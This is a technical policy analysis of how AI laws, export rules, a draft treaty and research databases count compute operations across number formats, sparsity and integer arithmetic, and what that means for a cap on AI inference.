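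The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 3 defines such an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. The definition doesn't distinguish numbers by length, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP64 one, and it has no rule for skipped multiplications. In programming, "assignment" means storing a value, so read literally, the definition would also count copying a number, though developers don't estimate training compute that way.

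Integer arithmetic falls outside the EU definition. This matters little for training, which mostly uses floating-point formats, but it would matter a great deal for a cap on inference. The Ascend 910 can do its 8-bit work in INT8, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes its efficiency as comparable to that of native FP8 hardware. If running a model in FP8 on H100s used up an operator's allowance under the cap, running the same model in INT8 on Ascend chips would use only the small part of it needed for the remaining floating-point steps.

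The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models offer two ways to estimate the training total. One works from the model's structure, and for most language models comes to about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. The other works from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak rate × utilization

For 1,000 H100s that train for 30 days at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak, this gives about 1.03 × 10^24 operations. The choice of peak rate doesn't affect the total if utilization is measured against the same peak. Using the sparse rate, for example, doubles the peak and halves the measured utilization to 20%. But a developer who combines the sparse rate with the 40% figure gets twice the true total, far outside the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow.

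President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53 uses the same wording and threshold, and it counts later fine-tuning toward the total. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and gives integer and floating-point operations as examples. All three leave out precision and sparsity. Including integers closes the gap left by counting only floating-point operations, but it also creates uncertainty. Computers use integer arithmetic for housekeeping, such as working out where in memory a number is stored, and the wording doesn't exclude this work.

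The 2023 order did set one threshold as a rate. It required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second, the same figure as Aguirre's cap. The number of H100s needed to reach it again depends on format and sparsity, and the phrase "theoretical maximum" best fits the smallest number, 25,300. About 10,000 B200s would be enough at their dense 4-bit rate. The order directed the Department of Commerce to refine these technical conditions, but it was revoked before any permanent definition replaced them.

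BIS wrote a more careful definition of training operations in its 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Its notes use the example of a single neural network layer with N weights. The layer performs N MACs, or 2N floating-point operations, to process one data point. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes another 2N MACs, or 4N operations. Training on D data points therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

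BIS wanted the count to include every step of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". That suggests counting the operations in the model's mathematics rather than those the chips execute, so the extra work a chip does on half-empty tiles would not count. Multiplications that a chip skips because a weight is zero probably would count, although the notes don't mention them or numerical precision.

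The rule also counted some inference toward the total. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data generated by one other model, the operations that generated the data counted. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. BIS added that no training operation should count twice.

The definition never took practical effect. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the entry for model weights.

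BIS thus weighted operations by bit length when it rated chips but used a raw count for training. The difference makes sense because a developer can calculate 6ND from the size of the model and the data without knowing which formats the chips used, and the total stays the same if the developer moves from 16 bits to 8. A chip's peak rate is meaningful only for a specified format. An inference cap could use either approach. The raw count in the AI laws is a reasonable start for a cap on operations performed, provided it includes integer operations, but those laws contain no method of adjusting for precision that a cap on hardware could use.

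### The H100 as a unit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines a training total with a measure of hardware. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would count either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of FP16 operations, "whichever is higher".

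Suppose a training run takes 6 × 10^23 operations and equivalence follows bit length. If all the operations use 8-bit numbers, they equal 3 × 10^23 operations in FP16. The raw count is higher, so the run counts as 6 × 10^23 and is legal. If they all use 32-bit numbers, they equal 1.2 × 10^24 operations in FP16 and the run is illegal. A developer therefore can't lower the count by switching from 16-bit numbers to shorter ones.

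The draft doesn't define "equivalent" or specify whether the comparison applies to the whole run or to each operation. This choice can change whether a run exceeds the limit. A run with 3.5 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits and the same number at 8 bits has an FP16 equivalent of 8.75 × 10^23, which is more than the raw total of 7 × 10^23 but still below the limit. If the developer picks the higher figure for each operation separately, the total is 1.05 × 10^24, which is above the limit.

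*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each defined as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a dense TPP of 15,824. According to the draft's commentary, speed of operation is the most relevant property of a chip, memory matters less, and the H100 is a familiar yardstick. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would be monitored, so that nobody could reach the training limit quickly on unmonitored chips.

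In a post about the thresholds, MIRI calculated that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. This assumes that the chips run at their dense 16-bit peak for two years, which no real program achieves. At their 8-bit peak, the same chips would need only 365 days, because the treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full. At 40% of that peak, they would need about 913 days. The 730-day figure is therefore a fair guide to the time needed, but not a minimum.

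Researchers who track the supply of computing power define the same unit differently. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. It accepts either FP8 or INT8, so the Ascend 910's 8-bit rate counts in full. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit rate instead.

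The description of that substitution doesn't specify which H100 rate to use for comparison. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no 8-bit mode. It counts as 0.4 of an H100 when compared with the H100's 16-bit rate, but 0.2 when compared with its 8-bit rate. The lower figure is more realistic for 8-bit work, since the chip would have to run it at 16-bit speed. This ambiguity is tolerable in a database, but a law would need to specify the rate.

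Epoch AI has changed the number format behind its H100-equivalent unit once. You and Owen (2024), in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, used FP16. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which shares its data through Epoch AI, also counted 16-bit operations when it put the US share of AI supercomputer performance at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. Epoch AI now prefers 8-bit formats because it understands that major labs use them widely for both training and inference. It says the choice usually makes little difference, since speed tends to rise in proportion as numbers get shorter. The B200, for example, equals about 2.5 H100s at either 8 or 16 bits.

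NVIDIA's B300 is an exception, and is in effect the imaginary B200 with faster 4-bit arithmetic. It runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. If its dense 8-bit rate is about 5,000 trillion operations per second, like the B200's, it equals 2.5 H100s by Epoch AI's method. But its 4-bit rate would then be 15,000 trillion, which gives a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 H100s.

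The two halves of the treaty's definition also give different limits for this chip. If its 16-bit rate also matches the B200's, an unmonitored cluster could contain six B300s under the FP16 test but only four under the TPP test. The draft's definition of a cluster adds up TPP, so the stricter test would probably apply.

The choice of number format can change how large one country's lead in computing power appears. IFP estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much AI computing power produced in 2026 as China if Blackwell chips were counted at their FP8 rate, and 49 times as much at their FP4 rate. It relied mainly on FP8 because that format was more common at leading labs in late 2025. It also noted that an older chip can store a model's weights in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which gives it some of the benefit of FP4. Storing weights in 4 bits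 has since become common, but the multiplications may still use a higher precision. Epoch AI can recalculate its whole database if its 8-bit unit becomes outdated, but a treaty would need an amendment procedure to change its unit.

Some units measure more than arithmetic. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which proposes a way to meter computing power, also uses the H100 as its baseline but scores chips on five properties: arithmetic speed (with a weight of 0.35), memory bandwidth (0.25), memory size (0.20), the speed of links between chips (0.15) and power (0.05). These initial weights come from industry experience and have not yet been calibrated. If the score is a simple weighted average, a chip with twice the H100's arithmetic speed and no other difference scores 1.35. That may be a sensible basis for a rental price, but if a cap were set in this unit, an operator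 would get about 48% more arithmetic under it by choosing these chips over H100s (2 / 1.35 = 1.48).

The proposal is at least clear that anyone who has only a sparse rate must halve it and record the original convention. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, makes the same conversion when it compares its chips with NVIDIA's.

### Benchmarks instead of peak rates

All these hardware measures depend on datasheet figures. A regulator could instead test how much useful work a machine does. The best-known tests for AI hardware are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. MLPerf Inference measures how many requests or tokens per second a system can process with a given model while meeting accuracy targets and, in some tests, limits on delay.

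A test like this avoids much of the dispute about operations. Participants may use shorter number formats only if the answers stay accurate enough. In the division meant for direct comparison, the rules forbid discarding nonzero weights, which excludes the pruning that structured sparsity usually needs. A chip that multiplies in an unusual way needs no special definition, because the test measures only its output. A cap could then be set in tokens per second with a reference model.

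The main objection is that a cap would give companies a reason to score poorly on MLPerf, which is easy to do. Companies now enter to show how fast their systems are, and spend months tuning their software. Under a cap, an inspector would need enough skill to tune the system independently. Datasheet figures are harder to understate because companies use the same datasheets to attract customers.

Better software can also raise a chip's score on the same model without any change in hardware, so a cluster that was legal in January might exceed the cap in June. A result for one model may not carry over to another, so a designer could build a chip that runs the reference model badly and the company's own model well.

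Advertised speedups depend heavily on the choice of test. NVIDIA advertised its Blackwell chips as 30 times as fast at inference as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The claim compared FP4 on Blackwell with FP8 on the H200 and used a workload that favors Blackwell's larger networks of chips. After adjusting for such choices and for price, IFP estimated that the two were nearly equal for many inference workloads, and that Blackwell had an advantage of up to five times on the workloads that suit it best.

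APP is a compromise between the two approaches. It takes its rates from the datasheet and its weights from benchmarks that the government studied once for each broad class of machine. An exporter has no test to manipulate, but the weights grow less accurate as hardware changes. For an inference cap, benchmarks may be more practical as a check on datasheet rates that seem suspiciously low, because a chip that exceeds its stated peak in a test has the wrong rating.

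### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Unit | Precision rule | Sparsity rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP | Millions of theoretical operations per second | Weight of 1/3 + bits/96 | Ignores unusually fast multiplication by 0 or 1 | Score rises as numbers get shorter |
| APP | Weighted trillions of operations per second | Counts only floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more | None | Many AI chips score little or nothing |
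| TPP | Trillions of operations per second × bits | Weight proportional to bit length | Dense rate | Measures peak capacity, not work done |
| EU AI Act | Training total in FLOP | None | None | Omits integer operations |
| 2023 US order (revoked), SB 53, RAISE Act | Training total in operations; the order also had a rate for clusters | None | None | Short and long numbers count equally |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Training total in operations | None | None stated | Unclear whether skipped operations count |
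| Draft treaty, training limit | Training total in FLOP | Raw count or FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher | None | "Equivalent" has no definition |
| Draft treaty, H100-equivalent | Multiple of one H100's speed | FP16 rate or TPP | Dense rate | The two tests can disagree |
| Epoch AI's H100-equivalent | Multiple of one H100's speed | 8-bit rate, or 16-bit if there is none | Dense rate | Ignores extra speed at 4 bits |
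| MLPerf | Time to train, or requests or tokens per second | Any permitted format that meets the accuracy target | No pruning in the main division | A company can deliberately score low |

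## What an operation is worth at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Adding up operations at different precisions requires an exchange rate between them. Under the training thresholds in AI laws, one 4-bit operation counts as much as one 16-bit operation, while under TPP, four 4-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation. An engineer could argue for a rate as high as sixteen to one, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks faster than their bit length. For comparing model performance, however, the rate may be below two to one, since models lose fairly little performance when developers train them to work with shorter numbers.

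### One cap under five counting rules

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, at two operations per parameter. A raw cap of 10^20 operations per second therefore allows 500 million tokens per second, whatever the number format.

A bit-weighted limit would have to be 16 × 10^20, or 1.6 × 10^21, to allow the same amount of 16-bit work as the raw cap. At 4 bits, each token uses 2 × 10^11 × 4 = 8 × 10^11 of that limit, so the operator can produce 2 × 10^9 tokens per second, four times as many as under the raw cap.

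The table applies five rules to the same model. Each gives a 16-bit operation a weight of 1 and allows 500 million tokens per second at 16 bits. The hardware and quality weights are explained below.

| Rule | Weight at 8 bits | Weight at 4 bits | Million tokens per second at 8 bits | Million tokens per second at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (raw count) | 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Bit length | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
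| Hardware cost (size of the multiplier) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Model quality (rough estimate) | 0.97 | 0.64 | 515 | 780 |
| Only 16-bit operations count | 0 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Running at their peak rates, 40,000 B200s would use up the raw cap at 16 bits, but it would take only 20,000 at 8 bits and 10,000 at 4 bits. Under the bit-weighted cap, the number is 40,000 in every format, because bit-weighting makes the count follow the capacity of the chips instead of the number of tokens.

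Careless drafting could produce the last row. If a law adopted Aguirre's 16-bit standard but nobody set the conversion factors, an operator who moved all of a model's multiplications to 4 bits would have almost nothing to report. APP, which uses 64 bits as its standard, has the same flaw.

A milder version of this rule would rate every chip by its 16-bit speed. This gives the same result as weighting by bit length for the B200, but a quite different one for newer chips.

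### What a multiplication costs in hardware

The case for a steeper weight comes from how circuits multiply. As in long multiplication on paper, each digit of one binary number multiplies each digit of the other. Two 4-bit numbers need 4 × 4 = 16 of these single-bit products, two 8-bit numbers need 64 and two 16-bit numbers need 256. The circuit then has to add the products. Abdolrashidi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit*, concluded that a multiplier for n-bit numbers needs roughly n² small adders, and that a multiplier for numbers twice as long is roughly equivalent to four of the shorter ones.

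Researchers compared image-recognition networks under two cost models. The linear model counts operations at 16, 8 and 4 bits as 16, 8 and 4 units, as in TPP. The quadratic model counts them as 16, 4 and 1. The linear model matched the hardware of the time, such as NVIDIA's A100, which runs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 and 1,248 trillion at 4. The researchers knew of no chip that followed the quadratic model.

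*PokeBNN* (Zhang, Zhang and Lew, 2021) turned the quadratic idea into a unit called arithmetic computation effort (ACE), which counts each multiply-accumulate (MAC) as the product of its two inputs' bit lengths. A 16-bit MAC counts as 256, an 8-bit one as 64 and a 4-bit one as 16. One advantage of ACE is that the total doesn't change when a long multiplication is split into short ones. An 8-bit multiplication still counts as 64 when it is built from 64 single-bit multiplications, whereas a count weighted by bit length would rise from 8 to 64.

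ACE also fits published energy figures well. For chips made on a 7-nanometer process, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.992 between ACE and the energy of an addition plus a multiplication. But that correlation is based on only five formats and depends heavily on the large gap between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The change in energy from one format to the next is much less regular than the overall fit. In the same data, an addition plus a multiplication takes 1,690 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) in FP32, 500 in FP16, 320 in BF16 and 77 in INT8.

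An FP16 operation takes 56% more energy than a BF16 operation, although both formats are 16 bits long. A floating-point multiplier multiplies the mantissas and adds the exponents, and addition takes much less energy than multiplication. Including the leading 1 that isn't stored, an FP16 mantissa has 11 bits and a BF16 mantissa has 8, so FP16 needs a larger multiplication. A weight based on the hardware resources an operation uses would have to treat the two formats differently.

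Measurements on a finished chip suggest a less steep rate. *FPnew* (2020), which describes an open-source floating-point unit, reports that energy per value fell by 60% from FP32 to FP16 and by 58% from FP16 to FP8. The saving from 8 to 4 bits may be smaller still. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a complete matrix unit and estimates that NVFP4 uses 0.55 times the energy and 0.54 times the area of an 8-bit floating-point format at the same speed. The circuits for running totals and scale factors probably limit the saving because they don't shrink in proportion to the multiplier.

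The table below shows the energy of one operation after each halving of bit length, as a fraction of its energy before. The fraction would be 0.5 under a linear weight and 0.25 under a quadratic weight.

| Step | Basis | Energy relative to the longer format |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16 | 7-nanometer figures in Zhang and colleagues | 0.30 |
| FP16 to INT8 | 7-nanometer figures in Zhang and colleagues | 0.15 |
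| BF16 to INT8 | 7-nanometer figures in Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 |
| FP32 to FP16 | Chip measurements in *FPnew* | 0.40 |
| FP16 to FP8 | Chip measurements in *FPnew* | 0.42 |
| 8-bit floating point to NVFP4 | Model by Chen and colleagues | 0.55 |

Researchers also disagree about the relative chip area of integer and floating-point units with the same bit width. Chen and colleagues put the area of an 8-bit integer unit at 0.79 times that of its floating-point counterpart, while *Integer or Floating Point?* (2023) found that 8-bit integer and floating-point MAC units have almost the same area. The comparisons used different designs, so both results may be right.

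Hardware cost is a poor basis for a legal weight because it depends on the manufacturing process and on design details that datasheets omit. A regulator would have to rely on the manufacturer or commission its own model of each chip. Bit length is a cruder measure, but anyone can look it up, and between 8 and 4 bits it comes close to the modeled cost.

### Scaling laws for precision

For a cap on AI systems, how well a model works with numbers of fewer bits arguably matters more than how much the multipliers cost. Researchers usually measure how well a model works by its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token of a text. Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

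Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to such a formula. They trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that using shorter numbers had about the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters and P bits performed like a 16-bit model with an effective number of parameters of about

N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

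where γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube is there because they shortened the numbers in three parts of the model: its weights, the values passing through it, and the values it stores for attention. At 16 bits the expression in brackets is close to 1. It falls slowly at first and then steeply as the number of bits becomes small.

To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues assumed that training compute was proportional to operations times bits, the same weighting as in TPP. They found an optimum of about 7 or 8 bits. Below 4 bits, a model would need to be more than four times as large to make up for the lost precision. They also compared a 16-bit model with an 8-bit model that has twice as many parameters. Both take the same compute to run by this measure, but the larger one reaches a lower loss.

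In that comparison, a bit-weighted cap would encourage an operator to choose the larger 8-bit model, because both models use the same allowance per token. Under a raw cap, the larger model would use twice as much, and the operator would have to decide whether the improvement was worth halving the number of tokens. Abdolrashidi and colleagues had similarly found that image-recognition networks working mostly at 4 bits were the most accurate for a given operation count under the linear weight.

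Converting a finished 16-bit model to shorter numbers is riskier than training it with them. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the damage grew with the amount of training data per parameter, and beyond some point more data made the converted model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) summarizes work by Ouyang and colleagues, who found that conversion does less damage to larger models and to those with less training. So an operator with a heavily trained small model may not be able to take advantage of a generous weight for 4-bit work, while one with a very large model probably can.

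These results are now mainly of historical interest. The main experiments used integer formats and models with at most 220 million parameters, with tests on models of up to 1.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula's predictions deviated significantly from actual results in low-precision floating-point training. Its replacement formula accounts separately for exponent bits, mantissa bits and the number of values that share a scale factor. The new formula also implies that at low precision, more training data helps only up to a limit, which is higher for larger models and numbers with more bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes a much simpler kind of model theoretically and describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as still mostly empirical.

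If the effect on quality depends on exponent bits, mantissa bits, model size and training data, no single number can describe what a 4-bit operation is worth. A legal weight based on quality could only be an average for typical models, and it would go out of date as training methods improve.

### Training and running models at 8 and 4 bits

Training at 8 bits reduces quality very little. Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, each once in BF16 and once in an 8-bit floating-point format. The 8-bit format raised the loss from 2.6727 to 2.6767 (0.15%) in the smaller model and from 2.4794 to 2.4821 (0.11%) in the larger one. Average scores on six common-sense tests fell from 56.89 to 56.86 for the smaller model and from 64.45 to 64.05 for the larger one.

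Training at 4 bits is harder. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each: one with 8 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. With the best combination of techniques, the final training loss was within 1.2% of the BF16 result for the first model and 0.81% for the second. With NVIDIA's earlier method, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points wider.

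Both of those runs kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens and the loss diverged. Short experiments would not have shown this. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

Other groups have reported gaps of similar size. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 340 million to 7 billion parameters. In one comparison, adding a new technique to NVIDIA's method narrowed the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59%. The paper also reports that a model fine-tuned in NVFP4 had scores comparable to a BF16 version's on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

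A gap of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that it can correspond to a large difference in size. A rough conversion is possible with the scaling law that Kumar and colleagues built on, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.174 + 0.179, or about 2.04, and 1.2% of that is about 0.025. Lowering the loss by 0.025 through size alone means reducing the middle term from 0.174 to 0.150, which takes about 12.5 billion parameters. By this estimate, a 4-bit model needs 12.5 billion parameters to match a 16-bit model with 8 billion, so each 4-bit operation is worth about 8 / 12.5 = 0.64 of a 16-bit one.

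The same calculation for the two 8-bit runs by Chen and colleagues gives a weight of about 0.97. These are the quality weights in the table of counting rules. They are rough, because the models differ in design and training data from those used to fit the formula. But the 4-bit figure is still 0.64 with the rather different constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 when they tried to replicate the formula.

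The estimate implies that a 4-bit operation is worth well over the quarter of a 16-bit operation that TPP assigns. It is based on models trained at 4 bits, which need no conversion to run at 4 bits. The evidence is weaker for models trained at 16 bits and converted afterward. NVIDIA states that the accuracy of NVFP4 is often within about 1% of FP8, but that is a manufacturer's claim about its own format.

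Chen and colleagues also measured the rounding error on the numbers inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their results imply a typical error of about 2.7% in the 8-bit floating-point format and 9.3% in NVFP4. Many of these errors cancel out in a layer's outputs, because each output is a sum of thousands of products. The size of the error depends mainly on the number of mantissa bits, and each extra bit halves it. A 6-bit format with three mantissa bits is therefore as precise as an 8-bit format with three, as long as the values stay within the 6-bit format's range.

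Developers increasingly release models, such as DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-OSS, that were trained with many of their weights in 4 bits, so 4-bit storage is normal for these models rather than a compromise the operator makes later. But if the chip multiplies in a format longer than 4 bits, the counting rule has to handle operations in that format.

Under a bit-weighted cap, a model that mixes precisions gets a smaller bonus than one that runs entirely at 4 bits. Suppose the model in the worked example does 85% of its operations at 4 bits and 15% at 16 bits, in line with the training runs by Agrusa and colleagues. The average length is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 16 = 5.8 bits, so the cap allows about 1,380 million tokens per second instead of 2,000 million. The raw cap still allows 500 million.

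### Chips with extra speed at low precision

Until recently it made little difference whether a regulator rated chips by their 16-bit speed or by TPP, because a chip's speed doubled each time the bit length halved. NVIDIA's newer chips don't follow this pattern. The table gives their peak rates in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
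| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 (training) or 50,000 (inference) |

NVIDIA and the trade site Wccftech both give this 4-bit rate for the B300, but some versions are slower. NVIDIA lists 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for an eight-chip system, or 13,500 trillion per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the same dense figure per chip and reports no gain over the B200 at 8 or 16 bits. The slower version has a TPP of 54,000, compared with 60,000 for the faster one.

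NVIDIA sacrificed speed in other kinds of arithmetic to achieve this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, the INT8 rate fell from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 300 trillion on the B300. A chip's relative speed in different formats depends as much on business decisions as on technical ones.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, departs from the pattern at 8 bits as well. By NVIDIA's figures, it runs FP8 about 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, slightly more than the factor of four that the quadratic cost model predicts. In 2021, Abdolrashidi and colleagues knew of no such hardware. The match could be a coincidence, though, because NVIDIA may have put most of the new circuitry into the formats its customers use.

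NVIDIA lists two 4-bit rates for Rubin, one for training and a higher one for inference. Lockwood's notes on the chip label the total for a group of 576 Rubins as sparse, and that total works out to the inference rate of 50,000 trillion operations per second for each chip. If the label is right, TPP would have to use the training rate, and Rubin scores 140,000 (35,000 × 4 or 17,500 × 8). If the inference rate is dense, the score is 200,000 (50,000 × 4).

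The next table shows how many H100s each chip equals under four ways of rating hardware. The raw count uses each chip's fastest format, which is 8-bit arithmetic for the H100.

| Chip | Raw count | Bit-weighted count | Quadratic weight | 16-bit rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rubin (training rate) | 17.7 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Rubin (inference rate) | 25.3 | 12.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

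Under a quadratic weight, or if only the 16-bit rate counts, the B300's extra 4-bit speed doesn't raise its rating. This would make a cap looser with each new generation of chips. A cap of 10^20 in 16-bit ratings allows 40,000 B200s, 40,000 B300s or 25,000 Rubins. Running the model with 100 billion active parameters at 4 bits, the B200s could produce 2 billion tokens per second, the B300s 3 billion, and the Rubins about 4.4 billion even at their lower 4-bit rate.

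With bit weighting, a compute cap allows the same 4-bit output from all three chips. A cap of 1.6 billion TPP allows 40,000 B200s, about 26,700 B300s or about 11,400 Rubins (counted at their training rate), and each group can produce 2,000 million tokens per second at 4 bits. But under this cap, the B300 suits only operators who use its fastest format. At 8 bits, the permitted B300s could produce about 670 million tokens per second, compared with 1,000 million for the permitted B200s, so an operator whose model needed 8-bit arithmetic would have a reason to keep the older chips.

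### Which count suits a cap on running AI

Aguirre's cap is meant to limit how fast an AI system can work, so a raw count suits it better than a bit-weighted one. Two copies of a model that produce tokens at the same rate should use the same allowance, and under a raw count they do, even if one runs at 16 bits and the other at 4. Under a bit-weighted count, the operator of the 4-bit copy could produce four times as many tokens under the same cap, at only slightly lower quality. A bit-weighted count makes more sense for export controls, where the government wants to know how much capacity a buyer gets and can't know which format the buyer will use.

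A raw count puts operators working at 4 bits at a disadvantage, because by the estimate above they get about 36% less value from each operation. But they need only a quarter as many B200s, so the saving on hardware would often outweigh the disadvantage. If lawmakers wanted to correct for the difference, a weight of about two-thirds for each 4-bit operation would fit the current evidence better than a quarter, though they would need to revise it regularly.

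Bit weighting also creates a loophole for formats that are shorter but no faster. NVIDIA lists the same rate for FP6 and FP8 on Rubin. If the cap applied to bit-weighted operations actually performed, an operator who switched from FP8 to FP6 could process a third more tokens under the same cap (8 / 6 = 1.33), even though the chips would perform the same number of operations per second.

The raw count also has a weakness, because a programmer can pack two short multiplications into one long one. To multiply both 5 and 3 by 7, a program can calculate 5,003 × 7 = 35,021 and read off both answers, 35 and 21. A regulator who counts the operations the chip executes would then count one multiplication instead of two. Long formats are slower, so the operator would need more hardware, but an operator at the legal limit might accept that. The remedy is to count the operations in the model's mathematics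 instead.

Such a count requires records of what the operator runs. A regulator who can only count chips could instead use each chip's fastest dense rate in any format. A cap of 10^20 operations per second would then allow 10,000 B200s, about 6,700 B300s or, using Rubin's training rate, about 2,900 Rubins. No operator could exceed 500 million tokens per second with the example model, but one who ran it at 16 bits on B200s would be limited to 125 million. The regulator could allow such operators more chips if they agreed to keep records of the formats they use.

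Another option is to keep TPP and set the limit by 4-bit work. A cap of 400 million TPP would allow 10,000 B200s, the same number as the raw count, but it would be stricter on older chips. Because the H100 has no fast 4-bit arithmetic, the cap would allow about 25,300 H100s instead of the raw count's 50,500, and they could produce only 250 million tokens per second at 8 bits.

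## Integers, mixed widths and formats without a clear bit length

The figure of about two operations per active parameter per token doesn't depend on the number format, so comparing a counting rule's total with it shows whether the rule over-counts or under-counts unusual arithmetic. A bit-weighted rule must also assign every operation a bit length, which is difficult when the two inputs have different lengths or when a number takes up more bits in memory than the calculation uses.

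### Integer arithmetic

To convert weights to INT8, a developer divides them by a scale factor and rounds the results to whole numbers. Chen and colleagues choose the scale factor so that the largest absolute value in a group becomes 127. For a group with the weights 0.418, −1.27 and 0.088, the scale factor is 1.27 / 127 = 0.01, and the weights become 42, −127 and 9. Multiplying these by 0.01 approximately restores the original weights, giving 0.42, −1.27 and 0.09.

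The chip converts the inputs in the same way. With a scale factor of 0.02, inputs of 2.54, 0.5 and −1.3 become 127, 25 and −65. The main calculation then uses only whole numbers:

42 × 127 + (−127) × 25 + 9 × (−65) = 1,574

Multiplying this by both scale factors (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002) gives 0.3148. The original numbers give 0.3123, so the error is less than 1%.

A limit that covers only floating-point operations would miss almost all of this work. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) describes a program for PC processors in which each scale factor covers a group of 128 numbers. Each group takes 256 integer operations, then two or three floating-point operations to apply the scale and add the result to the total. The limit would therefore undercount operations by a factor of roughly 100. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a model with 100 billion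 active parameters could produce about 50 billion tokens per second instead of 500 million, though somewhat fewer than 50 billion if other steps stayed in floating point.

An operator that switched to integers would lose little quality. Chen and colleagues converted 12 models from BF16 without retraining and compared their predictions with the originals'. With 32 numbers per scale factor, INT8 predictions were closer to the originals' than FP8 predictions were for all 12 models. They also estimate that an INT8 matrix unit uses 37% less energy than an FP8 unit of the same speed.

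At 4 bits, floating point did better than integers on all 12 models. Integer steps are evenly spaced, so one very large value in a group forces a large scale factor and leaves only coarse steps for the rest. A mathematical rotation that spreads out the large values reversed the result for groups of 16, but not for groups of 32.

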